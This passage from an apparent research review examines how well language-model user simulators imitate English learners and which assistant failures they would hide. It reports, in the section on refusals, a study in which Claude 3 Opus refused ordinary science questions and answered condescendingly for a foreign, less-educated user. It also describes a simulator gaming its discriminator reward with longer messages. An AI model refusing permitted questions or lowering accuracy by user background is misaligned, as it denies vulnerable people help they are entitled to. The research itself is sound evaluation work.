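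GPT-4o then marked eight features in the human and simulated interviews, and the researchers calculated how far apart the two sets were on each feature. Their formula is

d = I(X; Y | D) − I(X′; Y | D)

Here Y is how often a feature occurs, D is the English the speaker has been exposed to, X is what a person knows from their first language, and X′ is what the model has in its place. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | D) measures how much knowing the first language reduces uncertainty about the feature when D is already known. A smaller distance means the model is closer to real learners. Read literally, the formula compares only the strength of the influence, so a model with an equally strong but wrong "Japanese" influence would have a distance of zero. The published figures are distances between the human and simulated distributions, a stricter comparison.

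The table shows GPT-4o's results for Japanese speakers, and the number of first languages for which the extra material brought the model closer to people.

| Feature | Distance without first-language material | Distance with it | First languages that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement ("ten cars") | 0.037 | 0.010 | 6 of 7 |
| Tense agreement | 0.305 | 0.031 | 6 of 7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.685 | 0.160 | 7 of 7 |
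| Modal verbs ("might", "should") | 0.321 | 0.073 | 6 of 7 |
| Quantifiers and numbers ("some", "ten") | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0 of 7 |
| Noun–verb pairs ("drive a car") | 0.185 | 0.014 | 6 of 7 |
| Reference words ("she", "him") | 0.695 | 0.183 | 7 of 7 |
| Speech acts (questions, requests, commands) | 1.894 | 1.154 | 7 of 7 |

Across all seven languages, the extra material helped in 45 of 56 cases. The clear exception is quantifiers, where the longer prompt did worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that models favour concise conversational English, which often leaves out words like "some". But that would affect both prompts, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

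Speech acts improved for every language, but they also had the largest remaining distance in each. Distances may not be fully comparable across features, but the models had clearly not mastered speech acts, the only feature that includes requests.

The study also measures how often features occur, not whether speakers use them correctly or in the right place. "You must refund me" and "Could you refund me?" each contain one modal verb, so a simulator could match the human rate of modal verbs and still phrase every request wrongly. Bilingual reviewers checked a sample of the labels and found that GPT-4o had marked 84.1% of the features correctly. GPT-4o was also labelling interviews it had produced itself.

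The interview setting further limits the results because learners answer questions and have little reason to request anything. Gao and colleagues also group their results by first language, not proficiency. The study is good evidence that a prompt can make a model's English more like that of Japanese speakers in general, but it doesn't show that the model would return a jumper the way an A2 speaker from Japan would.

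### Politeness habits that are hard to remove

A model told to play a learner starts with its own habits of politeness. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked 156 people and three language models to comment on someone's performance, such as a piano piece. The models relied too much on hedging and other forms of polite distance, even where people preferred warmth or compliments. Learners often make direct requests, so a model playing one would have to be less distant and more direct.

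The models' answers also varied less than people's. In a multiple-choice version of the task, people given the same situation chose a range of options, while a model usually picked the same one each time. Giving the models different personas did little to change this. Twenty simulated learners with different personas might therefore all ask for a refund in nearly the same words.

Other people who compared the comments preferred the models' versions 66% of the time. A developer who chooses a simulator because its messages read well could easily choose the wrong one. The task involved feedback rather than requests, and the models are now old, so the effect may differ in size today.

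### Writing like a beginner and reading like an expert

Suppose an assistant writes, "I can waive the restocking fee provided the headphones are unopened; otherwise we'll issue store credit." A simulator told to write at A2 level might reply, "Box is open. I no want credit, I want money." The reply has a beginner's grammar, but it makes sense only if the model understood "provided", "unopened" and "store credit". A real A2 reader might recognise "can", "fee" and "headphones", assume the news is good and type "Yes, thank you."

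Although both replies are invented, the problem they show follows from how simulators work. An instruction about writing level changes the text the model produces, but the model still receives the assistant's whole message and can use everything it has learned about English to interpret it.

Yang and colleagues measured this mismatch in simulated students. One part of their test compares the mistakes in a simulator's essays with those of a particular learner of English. Another part gives the simulator a teacher's comment on a mistake and checks whether it produces the right correction. Both parts are scored from 0 to 1, and the figures are averages over 15 learners.

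| Simulator | Match with the learner's mistakes | Correct response to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small model without special training | 0.513 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0.472 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5.4 with a prompt | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| The same small model after training on learners' work | 0.562 | 0.642 |

GPT-5.4 was no better than the small untrained model at reproducing the learner's mistakes, but it was far better at acting on the teacher's comments. Yang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of prompted models, which follow guidance fluently but don't reproduce the ability of the student they are playing.

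Training improved both scores, but the score for responding to the teacher doesn't measure realistic understanding. A simulator gets credit for producing the right correction whether or not the real learner would have, so one that never misunderstood a teacher would score 1. This scoring suits Yang and colleagues' purpose of training tutors whose guidance works, but a developer looking for confusing explanations needs a simulator that sometimes fails to understand them.

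The Sierra benchmark of spoken calls, which covers English and five other languages, removes misunderstanding even more directly. Its simulated callers receive a transcript of the assistant's words instead of the audio, so a badly pronounced number can't mislead them. Ray and colleagues chose this design to keep speech-recognition errors out of the results. But Grok, the assistant that completed the most tasks (75.1% on average), made a noticeable speech error in about one in five of its utterances. Some of those errors would presumably have confused a real caller, particularly one listening in a second language.

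Developers can write comprehension problems into a conversation. Jang and colleagues did this for invented bilingual users with limited, working or native-level command of their second language. Their prompt for generating the conversations listed possible signs of difficulty, such as asking for a shorter explanation or having trouble with an idiom. These signs are useful for testing whether an assistant notices that someone is struggling. But they are all visible in the conversation, and a customer who types "yes" to the wrong summary may show none of them because they may not know that anything is wrong.

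Hiding words above the learner's level before the simulator sees the assistant's reply might simulate silent misunderstanding, since the simulator would at least be unable to use every word. However, a strong model could often guess the missing words, and a visible gap might prompt it to ask a question that a real reader wouldn't think to ask. Another option is to train a model on assistant messages paired with learners' actual replies, including the mistaken ones. Both ideas are hypotheses, and both depend on knowing what learners at each level tend to misread.

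### Keeping to a level

Even the writing level may not last through a conversation. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) instructed four fairly small models to act as Spanish tutors for students at A1, B1 or C1. Each model also played the student, using a separate chat history. They ran 360 conversations of nine turns each and measured the difficulty of the tutor's Spanish with readability formulas, message length and sentence structure.

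The prompts worked at first. On a readability scale where higher scores mean easier text, B1 tutors averaged 4 to 9 points below A1 tutors, and C1 tutors 12 to 17 points below. As the conversations went on, messages at all three levels tended to get harder to read, and the differences between levels shrank. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this alignment drift and conclude that a prompt alone is too fragile for long conversations.

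They measured the tutor's Spanish, not the student's, so the result applies only indirectly to simulated learners. Their student prompt also didn't mention a level, so an A1 tutor may have been talking to a student who wrote fluent Spanish, and the tutor's messages may have drifted towards that style. A simulated A2 customer would be in a similar position, because every turn would add more of the assistant's polished English to the conversation. Service conversations in Seshadri and colleagues' study averaged about 15 turns, so nine is not unusually long. Larger and newer models may keep to their level better, but a developer shouldn't assume so from the first message.

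### What happens when the prompt asks for realism

The trial mentioned earlier, in which a more realistic prompt made the overall match worse, shows how difficult it is to adjust several behaviours together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used what they had learned about real customers to write a new prompt for the GPT-5-mini simulator, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested it on 50 tasks. The figures in the table are percentages of the user's messages, except in the last two rows and the row on the first two messages.

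| | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Contains a clarifying question | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Expresses emotion or frustration | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Changes plan | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Contains a long dash | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
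| Calibration error (percentage points) | n/a | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index (0 to 100) | n/a | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness, clarifying questions and the timing of information all became more like those of people. The instruction about uncertainty overshot, producing twice the human rate, and the instruction about frustration had the opposite of its intended effect. Dashes also became more common, though the prompt doesn't appear to have mentioned them. A learner profile would need many more instructions, and each could have similar side effects. Zhou, Sun and colleagues point out that one small experiment doesn't prove prompting can't work.

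Changing one behaviour also had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use words such as "please" and "sorry" at most once or twice in a conversation. In a separate test, they gave it a typical first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The table shows the calibration error after each change for young adults in three countries, calculated from the changes they report.

| | Original prompt | Less polite | Local name and city |
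|---|---|---|---|
| India | 18.9 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 11.4 | 24.2 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Limiting politeness helped for India and Kenya but not for Nigeria, even though people in all three countries were polite in a similar share of their messages. It also raised the error for speakers of Standard American English overall. The name and city made the match for Kenya much worse. A developer who tested this prompt only on Indian users would have thought it worked.

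Even the apparent improvement for Indian participants may come partly from comparing people and simulators on different groups of tasks. The assistant succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indian participants, 50.0% with the original simulator and 55.6% with the simulated customer from Mumbai, so the change moved the simulator's success rate further from the participants'. The calibration error could still fall because the researchers re-sorted the tasks into difficulty levels after each change, using the new simulator's results. In the politeness test, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level.

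### Training on what people wrote

Developers can also train a model on real users' messages. Tarek Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8B, released in 2025, to produce the user's side of recorded chatbot conversations. It sounds more natural but often fails to follow complicated instructions. In the customer-service tests by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, it sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as a customer service agent. Evaluators could then blame the assistant for a failure the simulator caused.

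Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with a successor, UserLM-2.0, described in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. They first trained the model on users' messages, then had it practise whole conversations, rewarding it for conveying the details of its task and for sounding like a real user. A second model, called a discriminator, supplied the reward for sounding natural by trying to tell real users from simulated ones.

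When the discriminator stayed fixed, the simulator soon learned to fool it by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. A conversation counted as acceptable if it ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying the instructions, conveyed at least 80% of the task's details and was classified as human-written by at least one of three detectors. The finished simulator met this standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. Although more than half of its conversations still failed, the result shows that a simulator can both sound natural and stay on task.

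This kind of training makes a simulator imitate the people in the data. If few of them are A2 speakers, or nobody knows which ones are, the discriminator has no separate standard for A2 speakers and may even learn to reject their writing as unusual. The essays that Yang and colleagues used were written by learners, but for a course and not to get something done. Training a simulator of A2 customers would require conversations between an assistant and writers whose first language and level are known.

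A developer would also need enough writing samples from each person. Yang and colleagues adapted each of their English-learner simulators to one person using 73 training records, but most learners in the collection had written only a few essays. The 15 learners they simulated were therefore probably unusually persistent. For most customers, a developer could at best simulate a group rather than the individual.

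### Callers written by native speakers

Benchmark builders have had more success simulating native speakers. In the Sierra benchmark, native speakers reviewed 180 sampled calls and blamed the simulated caller for the first serious error in only five. They gave the callers an average of 3.05 out of 4 for qualities such as plausible behaviour. Ray and colleagues still warn that their callers may not handle timing or repair misunderstandings as people do.

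The localized callers revealed a fault that callers with English names would not have. Korean and Mandarin speakers put the family name first, and assistants often entered the parts in the wrong order when looking up an account. Exact lookups succeeded in 81 to 85% of English calls but only 26 to 56% of Korean ones. A Korean customer writing in English could have the same problem, so local knowledge such as name order would be useful in a simulated learner too.

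*SEATauBench* changed the language in stages. The assistants' average success rate was 0.62 when everything was in English, 0.61 when only the conversation was in one of five Asian languages, and 0.51 when the company's policies, database and tools were in that language too. The same large model played the customer throughout, and it wasn't told to imitate someone with limited knowledge of the language. The small drop from 0.62 to 0.61 therefore shows that these assistants could hold a conversation in, say, Vietnamese, but it doesn't predict how well they would serve a Vietnamese speaker who struggles in English.

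Native speakers could review a simulated learner in a similar way, but they could check its writing more easily than its comprehension. A teacher in Seoul can probably tell whether a message reads as if an intermediate Korean student wrote it. She would find it much harder to judge from the transcript whether that student would have understood the assistant's previous reply.

### The risk of caricature

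A persona can also turn into a caricature, with the same few recognisable traits in every message. An example from Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggests how this happens. In a task about exchanging a luggage set, a real participant gave a name and ZIP code and asked if it was all right not to have the order number. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote that it was crossing its fingers and might be "cursed with bad luck today". The researchers chose this example to illustrate excessive hedging, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

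Odd word order could be one such trait in a simulated learner. Gao and colleagues report that GPT-4o, playing an Urdu speaker, wrote "Lahore University I study", which follows Urdu word order. They note that Urdu-speaking learners do write like this. But a customer who wrote every sentence that way would be a caricature, and none of the eight features Gao and colleagues use directly measures word order.

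Averages can hide this problem. Suppose real A2 speakers each leave out about 30% of articles. If 30% of simulated speakers left out every article and the rest left out none, the average would be the same, but no simulated speaker would write like a real learner. Comparing how much individuals vary within each group would reveal the difference.

A simulator doesn't always produce caricatures. Seshadri and colleagues saw no obvious stereotypes in the conversations where they gave the simulator a local name and city. But the same prompt made the simulator match Kenyan users much less closely, so messages that look free of stereotypes can still give misleading results.

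### Does more realism make a better test?

Greater realism is worth the effort only if it makes the test more accurate. The best evidence that it can comes from conversational search. *AutoSim* compares simulators that rely on prompts with one trained on real users' messages. It scores each by how well a classifier can separate real from simulated messages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No prompt brought the score below 0.85, and adding examples of real messages to the prompt left it at 0.94. Training brought it down to 0.45. Gao and colleagues found that examples helped, but they measured particular features, and a simulator can improve on several of those while remaining easy to recognise.

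The trained simulator also gave more accurate estimates of how well the search systems worked. The study looked at cases where real users' queries found little, and scored the search results from 0 to 1. The prompted simulator overestimated this score by 0.136, because its queries found useful passages that people's had missed. Telling it to write briefly reduced the error to 0.087. With the trained simulator, the error was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero.

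Yang and colleagues report that training with their simulated student produced a better chess tutor. Experienced players judged 90.5% of that tutor's responses to be free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with a prompted GPT-5.4 as the student. But only the first tutor was rewarded for describing the board correctly and using the intended teaching style, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from a more realistic student.

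These gains don't apply to every use of a simulator. In *AutoSim*, the ranking of search systems was already close to the human reference before any training. In the search study described earlier, the least humanlike simulator could give the best ranking. Zhou, Sun and colleagues' prompt made the simulator's politeness more realistic but its success rates less realistic.

The search result suggests that work on simulating second-language speakers should start with the limits on what they can express and understand, before their grammar mistakes. The prompted simulator was misleading because it could put into words what real users couldn't, and shortening its messages removed only about a third of the error. A simulated learner that drops articles but always finds the right word for the problem and always understands the answer would probably mislead a developer in much the same way.

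## Which helpfulness failures would stay hidden?

A simulator's phrasing distorts a test only when wording affects what the assistant does. Researchers have measured this effect by wording the same request in different ways.

### One request in fourteen versions

Chen and colleagues took requests from three existing tests of email assistants and had a language model rewrite each one in ten styles. Six styles (indirect, formal, casual, verbose, emotional and ungrammatical) were meant to be challenging. The other four (direct, concise, calm and grammatical) were plain rewrites, included to check that rewriting alone did no damage. A rule-based program added versions in four English varieties, using as many features of each variety as it could, which Chen and colleagues call a deliberate worst case.

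A program checked that the rewrites kept numbers and details such as usernames. A second model judged their meaning and style and, for most of the challenging styles, whether a person might have typed the message. Two of the researchers also labelled 120 rewrites. They agreed every time on whether the request had stayed the same, and about four times in five on style and naturalness.

In EnronQA, the assistant searches a person's email archive to answer a question. In ToolTalk, it works through a conversation using 28 tools, and it fails the whole conversation if it misses one required tool call or takes one incorrect action. In WorkBench, it carries out an email task, and a program checks whether the mailbox and other records are correct afterward. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra scored with the original wording and how many percentage points it gained or lost with each version.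 Bold marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Version of the request | EnronQA (400 questions) | ToolTalk (50 conversations) | WorkBench (90 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | **−3.2** | **−22.4** | **−10.7** |
| Formal | −1.0 | **−13.9** | **−12.2** |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | **−3.0** | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | **−8.5** |
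| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | **−9.3** | −4.1 |
| Indian English | **−3.9** | **−14.7** | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | **−2.6** | **−8.7** | **−7.0** |
| Nigerian English | **−2.7** | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | **−2.7** | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Indirect phrasing was the only style that lowered scores on all three tests. It also lowered the scores of the two other models Chen and colleagues tried, by 19.7 and 14.3 points on ToolTalk. GPT-5.6-terra scored highest with the original wording, but more styles clearly hurt it than hurt either of the other models.

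The evidence about learner-like grammar is much weaker. The ungrammatical version clearly lowered scores only on ToolTalk, where the concise version, which was supposed to be harmless, lowered them almost as much (9.0 points). With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, ungrammatical requests lowered the ToolTalk score by 17.3 points, so grammar may matter more for some models. But the instructions for this style required unusual word order in every message, as in "this report, when you send?", and few learners write like that all the time.

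The style labels also don't match those in most research on learners. Chen and colleagues count "I would like to know" as indirect, along with real hints, and "Could you please confirm" as formal. The results therefore can't show how much less helpful an assistant is when a user hints instead of saying "I want". They do suggest that "could you" requests, which learners use more as they improve, can cause problems too.

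#### Actions left undone

With indirect and formal requests, the assistants mainly did less. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that GPT-5.6-terra made fell by 11.3 percentage points with indirect requests and 10.3 with formal ones, while the rate of incorrect actions did not clearly change. On WorkBench, it used no tool in 12.2% of the formal tasks, compared with 0.4% of the originals, which accounts for nearly all of the loss with formal requests. With indirect requests, it almost always used a tool, but its calls matched the required ones less often.

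In some of these omissions, the assistant may have asked a sensible question instead of acting. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the assistants could ask for clarification, and the scoring would have penalised them for asking. Before each turn in ToolTalk, a program rebuilds the conversation from a record in which everything went correctly, so nobody would have answered a question. WorkBench checks only the final state, so an assistant that replied "Do you want me to delete this email?" would get the same score as one that ignored the request, although a real user could have typed "yes".

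The WorkBench figure for indirect requests is also somewhat doubtful. Only 64 of the 90 indirect rewrites passed the checks. The others usually failed because hiding the action also removed the detail that identified the email. The published results still count all 90 tasks, so some of the 10.7-point loss may come from requests that left out something the assistant needed.

### How much do mistakes in English matter?

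Zhou, Lin and Jurgens tested writing tasks, such as drafting an email or summarising an argument. Their FABLE dataset contains 190,911 machine translations of Chinese prompts into English. Each translation has a target level from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capital letters). One version at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

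The researchers gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 5. They also gave the rating model a good translation of the Chinese original, so it could assess whether each reply met the writer's actual need. Its ratings correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of human raters.

Each one-level improvement in a quality of the prompt went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the reply's rating. If the effect is the same at every level, moving from the bottom to the top in one quality would raise the rating by 0.12 to 0.42 points. Making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. Content and mechanics mattered most, though a prompt with less content may also be a smaller request.

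The 34 models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies. But prompts with weak content, organisation or vocabulary tended to get replies that were weak in the same way. This second finding comes from only three fairly small models.

An earlier study seems to contradict FABLE. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) asked six models to translate sentences and added mistakes to the instructions. The correlation between translation quality and the altered prompt's similarity to the original was 0.49 for ordinary spelling mistakes, 0.75 for spelling by sound (as in "Tranzlate thees"), and only 0.18 for phrases that a beginner or intermediate learner might use. The simpler wording of these phrases sometimes helped. Choosing a different prompt changed the results more than most realistic mistakes did.

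Much of the conflict arises because the mistakes affected different parts of the prompt. Schmidtová and colleagues left the sentence to be translated and the names of the two languages intact, so the prompt still contained everything needed for the translation. Some models produced valid translations even when random changes made the rest of the instruction unreadable. In FABLE, the weaker English affected the whole message, including details the reply had to use.

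The studies also measured different outcomes. Schmidtová and colleagues found that mistakes mostly made models add unwanted text or answer in the wrong language, while the translation itself stayed about as good. A learner has to read an extra paragraph of explanation to find out whether it matters, whereas most people can ignore it.

Where the two studies overlap, they largely agree. Spelling mattered more than grammar in both, and translation requests in FABLE were among those least affected by grammar and mechanics. When Zhou, Lin and Jurgens compared prompts with similar meanings, better grammar was even associated with lower ratings, though again only with three models. Missing articles are therefore probably a minor problem for the assistant, and a misspelled product name or a missing detail is more likely to cause a bad answer.

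#### Prompts written by real people

Both of those studies used artificial mistakes. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers of English. Participants saw a task and the desired answer, then wrote a prompt to get that answer from a model.

On tasks with one correct answer, the five models did at most about one percentage point better for native speakers. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. On the one subjective task, which involved food reviews, all five models did better for non-native speakers. GPT-4o scored 84% for them and 77% for native speakers, partly because it more often overestimated how positive the native speakers meant to be. Results on text-generation tasks were also better for non-native speakers.

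When Reusens and colleagues correctly told the models whether the writer was a native speaker, every model did better for native speakers on the tasks with one correct answer. A simulated user that keeps mentioning that it is Korean could therefore lower the assistant's performance, while a real customer who never brings it up would not.

These small gaps are less reassuring about beginners than about people with good English, because participants needed English at the level of a high-school or university degree and the researchers discarded prompts from people who had misunderstood the task. The task was also to answer multiple-choice questions, each of which takes a single reply and doesn't require changing anyone's account.

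### Hints in English and Korean

Other researchers have directly tested whether models understand the purpose of an indirect request. Korean is the only other language these tests cover. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of a situation with a short utterance and asked them to choose what the speaker wanted from four answers. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the study's two strongest models.

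| Kind of request | Example | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally indirect | Can you open the window? | 93% | 100% |
| Strong hint | I wish we had some fresh air. | 100% | 86% |
| Mild hint | The air feels stuffy. | 70% | 75% |

These models understood most strong hints but missed more than a quarter of the mild ones. Many of the errors by the study's eight models came from treating a hint as a plain description. The benchmark has only 45 English and 57 Korean items, so a few different answers could noticeably change the percentages. When Kim and colleagues paired the utterances with the wrong pictures, accuracy in English fell from 82% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 93% to 80% for Gemini 3. In a text chat, an assistant has no picture and would have to rely on something like the customer's order history.

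People miss hints too. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 older models with 52 Korean speakers. For requests and suggestions phrased as statements, people chose the intended meaning 72.5% of the time and the best model 63.3%. In one item, a restaurant employee said "It's sold out" to suggest that waiting customers go elsewhere, and every person and every model took it as information. An assistant can hardly be blamed for missing such a hint, and asking a question may be the best it can do.

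Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, tested whether telling a model what kind of answer the user wants improves its replies. They wrote 30 messages with an unstated purpose. For instance, someone who writes that their laptop keeps crashing probably wants advice. Participants rated the model's replies as more relevant and of higher quality when it also received a short description of the likely purpose. This suggests that a model can fail to recognise what someone wants even when it is able to give useful help. However, the models were old, and the description may have improved the replies in other ways.

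None of these tests used hints written by learners. The tests also required the model to interpret or answer a single message, whereas a customer-service assistant has to decide whether to change an order.

### From one message to a hidden failure

A loss on a single message does not necessarily mean that the conversation fails, because the user can try again. The loss that remains is

final loss = share of requests mishandled × share of those the user doesn't get fixed

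Suppose an assistant mishandles 20 of every 100 hints. If fluent customers get 80% of these mistakes fixed, 4 failures remain. If learners get only 40% fixed, 12 remain. A simulator that always notices the problem and rephrases perfectly would leave none. A single-message test would show 20 failures in all three cases. These numbers are invented, and there appear to be no data on how often learners succeed at such repairs. Even a successful repair takes extra turns, time and effort, as Zhou, Lin and Jurgens point out.

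A simulator hides a failure if learners do something the simulator doesn't and that behaviour makes the assistant less helpful. The table labels the evidence for each of these two steps. "Measured" means a study recorded the behaviour, possibly in another group or with synthetic messages. "Inferred" means it follows from measurements in a related setting, and "conjectured" means it is plausible but untested. The overall label is no stronger than that of the weakest step, and it is at most "inferred" when it combines separate measurements.

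| Possible failure | Learners do this | Simulators don't | The assistant helps less | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hint goes unanswered | Conjectured | Inferred | Measured | Conjectured |
| The request gets lost among explanations | Measured in emails | Conjectured | Measured in email search | Conjectured |
| The assistant never asks for a missing detail | Inferred | Measured | Inferred | Inferred |
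| Weaker writing gets a weaker draft | Measured | Measured | Measured in three small models | Inferred |
| The user doesn't contest an error | Conjectured | Conjectured | Inferred | Conjectured |

#### Hints left unanswered

Suppose a customer hints that a jacket is too small, and the assistant only sympathises and offers a size chart. A customer who doesn't know the word "exchange" may thank the assistant and leave. A simulator with the same task would probably ask for an exchange in its first message, because its instructions include that goal and simulators tend to volunteer the information the assistant needs.

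Assistants completed less work when requests were indirect, so this failure is realistic. How common it is depends on how often learners hint to an assistant, which is unknown. If they mostly type direct requests such as "I want bigger size", it will be rare.

A simulator could even make the assistant look worse than it is with such customers. If the simulator's polite messages resemble the formal requests in Chen and colleagues' study, they could trigger omissions that a learner's blunt messages would not. This is also a conjecture, because nobody has compared the two kinds of message in the same test.

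#### Requests lost among explanations

Intermediate learners sometimes surround a request with more reasons and apologies than native speakers do. The closest test of this is Chen and colleagues' verbose style, which placed the request in the middle of chatter about the writer's day. The drop in accuracy depended mostly on the search system. With a keyword search, accuracy on EnronQA fell by about 26 points. The search returned the right email in its top five results for 95.7% of the least padded quarter of messages, compared with 44.6% of the most padded quarter. With a more modern search system, accuracy fell by only 3 points. The verbose style caused no clear loss on ToolTalk or WorkBench.

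Across all the rewriting styles, when the search failed to find the right email, GPT-5.6-terra still gave a confident answer in 74.3% of cases, so customers may not notice the failure.

Simulators might reveal this failure instead of hiding it, because they tend to write more than people do. Learners also seem to explain less to a machine than to a person. When they do explain, it's usually about the request, unlike the chatter in the test, so a reason such as "I have a party on Saturday" might help the assistant find the right solution.

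#### Missing details that nobody asks for

Learners may leave out a detail because they lack the words for it or don't realise that it matters. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) studies agents that use a computer on behalf of other groups, and its results suggest how much this can vary. Requirements that the user never mentioned accounted for 22.9% of the losses for seniors and 6.2% for experts. Overall, though, in 59.9% of the unsuccessful cases the agent had dealt with every requirement the user raised and still failed to meet at least one, so missing information was not the main problem.

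A good assistant asks for missing information, but many rarely do. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents incomplete or ambiguous tasks and compared several harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. In most harnesses, agents asked for information 8.5 to 10.7% of the time, though in one they asked 26.6% of the time. *AM-Bench* estimates that answers to the agents' questions would raise the success rate by 15.3 points on tasks where the goal was unclear.

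Simulators can hide this weakness because they give more information early, so the assistant has less to ask about. They also make bad questions look harmless. In *LHAW* (2026), where agents could question a simulated user, the most common fault was asking several things at once. A simulator can answer a four-part question in full, but an A2 customer might answer only the part she understood, and the assistant could then carry on without the rest.

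An assistant can also state an assumption and proceed, which *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts separately from asking a question. This may be more convenient for a fluent reader than answering questions. But a customer has to understand a sentence like "I'll assume you want store credit" to object to it, and a simulator will always understand it.

#### Weaker drafts for weaker writers

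Someone with limited English may ask an assistant to write a job application because they can't write a good one themselves. If the reply matches the vocabulary and organisation of their prompt, they get a weaker application than a fluent speaker would. They may not be able to tell, in which case they would have no reason to ask for a better one.

A simulator that writes fluent prompts would mostly receive the stronger letter. A success rate wouldn't show the difference, since both users got a letter. The evidence for each step is fairly direct, but the prompts in FABLE were machine translations, and newer or larger models may copy less from the user's writing.

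#### Errors the user doesn't contest

When an assistant refunds the wrong item, a fluent customer can say so. A learner may misread the message, as with the mistaken "yes" described earlier, or may notice the mistake and not know how to explain it.

It is unknown whether learners let more errors pass than fluent speakers do, and how often simulators do so is also uncertain. A simulator understands every message, which should help it notice mistakes, but in the customer-service tests simulators tended to go along with them. A failure stays hidden only when the simulator objects to an error that a learner would accept. If the simulator accepts the error as readily as a learner would, the database check records the same failure for both.

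Existing tests with difficult users don't settle this. The simulated users in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) became impatient, changed the subject or asked for unavailable services. Agents generally did worse with them. When users asked for unavailable services, one large model's success rate fell to 80.2% of its usual level. Users like these make their dissatisfaction obvious, so an assistant could learn to handle all of them and still fail a customer who politely accepts the wrong refund.

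## Which safety failures would stay hidden?

A misunderstanding about a jacket wastes the customer's time or money. A misunderstanding can do far more harm when someone asks about chest pain, hints that they no longer want to live, or types "yes" to deleting an account. This section covers safety failures that harm the user, not attacks on the system. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and mental health.

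### Refusals that depended on a biography

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether models treat people differently according to their English, education and country. The researchers put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions on school science or common misconceptions. In one biography, Alexei from a Russian village says he had little schooling and speaks English "but not fancy, yes?" The table shows how often each model refused to choose an answer.

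| User described in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused much more often, and only when the user was both foreign and less educated. For example, it would not tell Alexei when in the cycle ovulation usually occurs, and offered to talk about fishing or old cars instead. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less-educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated users.

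All three models also answered the questions about misconceptions significantly less truthfully when given a non-native speaker's biography than when given none. In a separate comparison of two Iranian users whose biographies were worded very similarly, Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for the highly educated user and 69.3% for the other.

These results don't show how a model reacts to learner English, because the questions were in standard English. Few people would give an introduction like Alexei's before asking a biology question. In several published examples, Claude also seems to have spoken as the person in the biography instead of answering him, saying things like "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". Some of the apparent contempt may be role-play, but a real user would find it just as insulting.

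The design has become more relevant in one way because, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out, assistants that remember earlier conversations may hold much the same information about a user as a biography. A simulated user who starts each test with an empty memory can't reveal failures that depend on that information.

### What newer models do instead

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment exactly on models from 2025 or 2026. Related tests suggest that outright refusals of ordinary questions are now rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, mostly in Swahili and Zulu.

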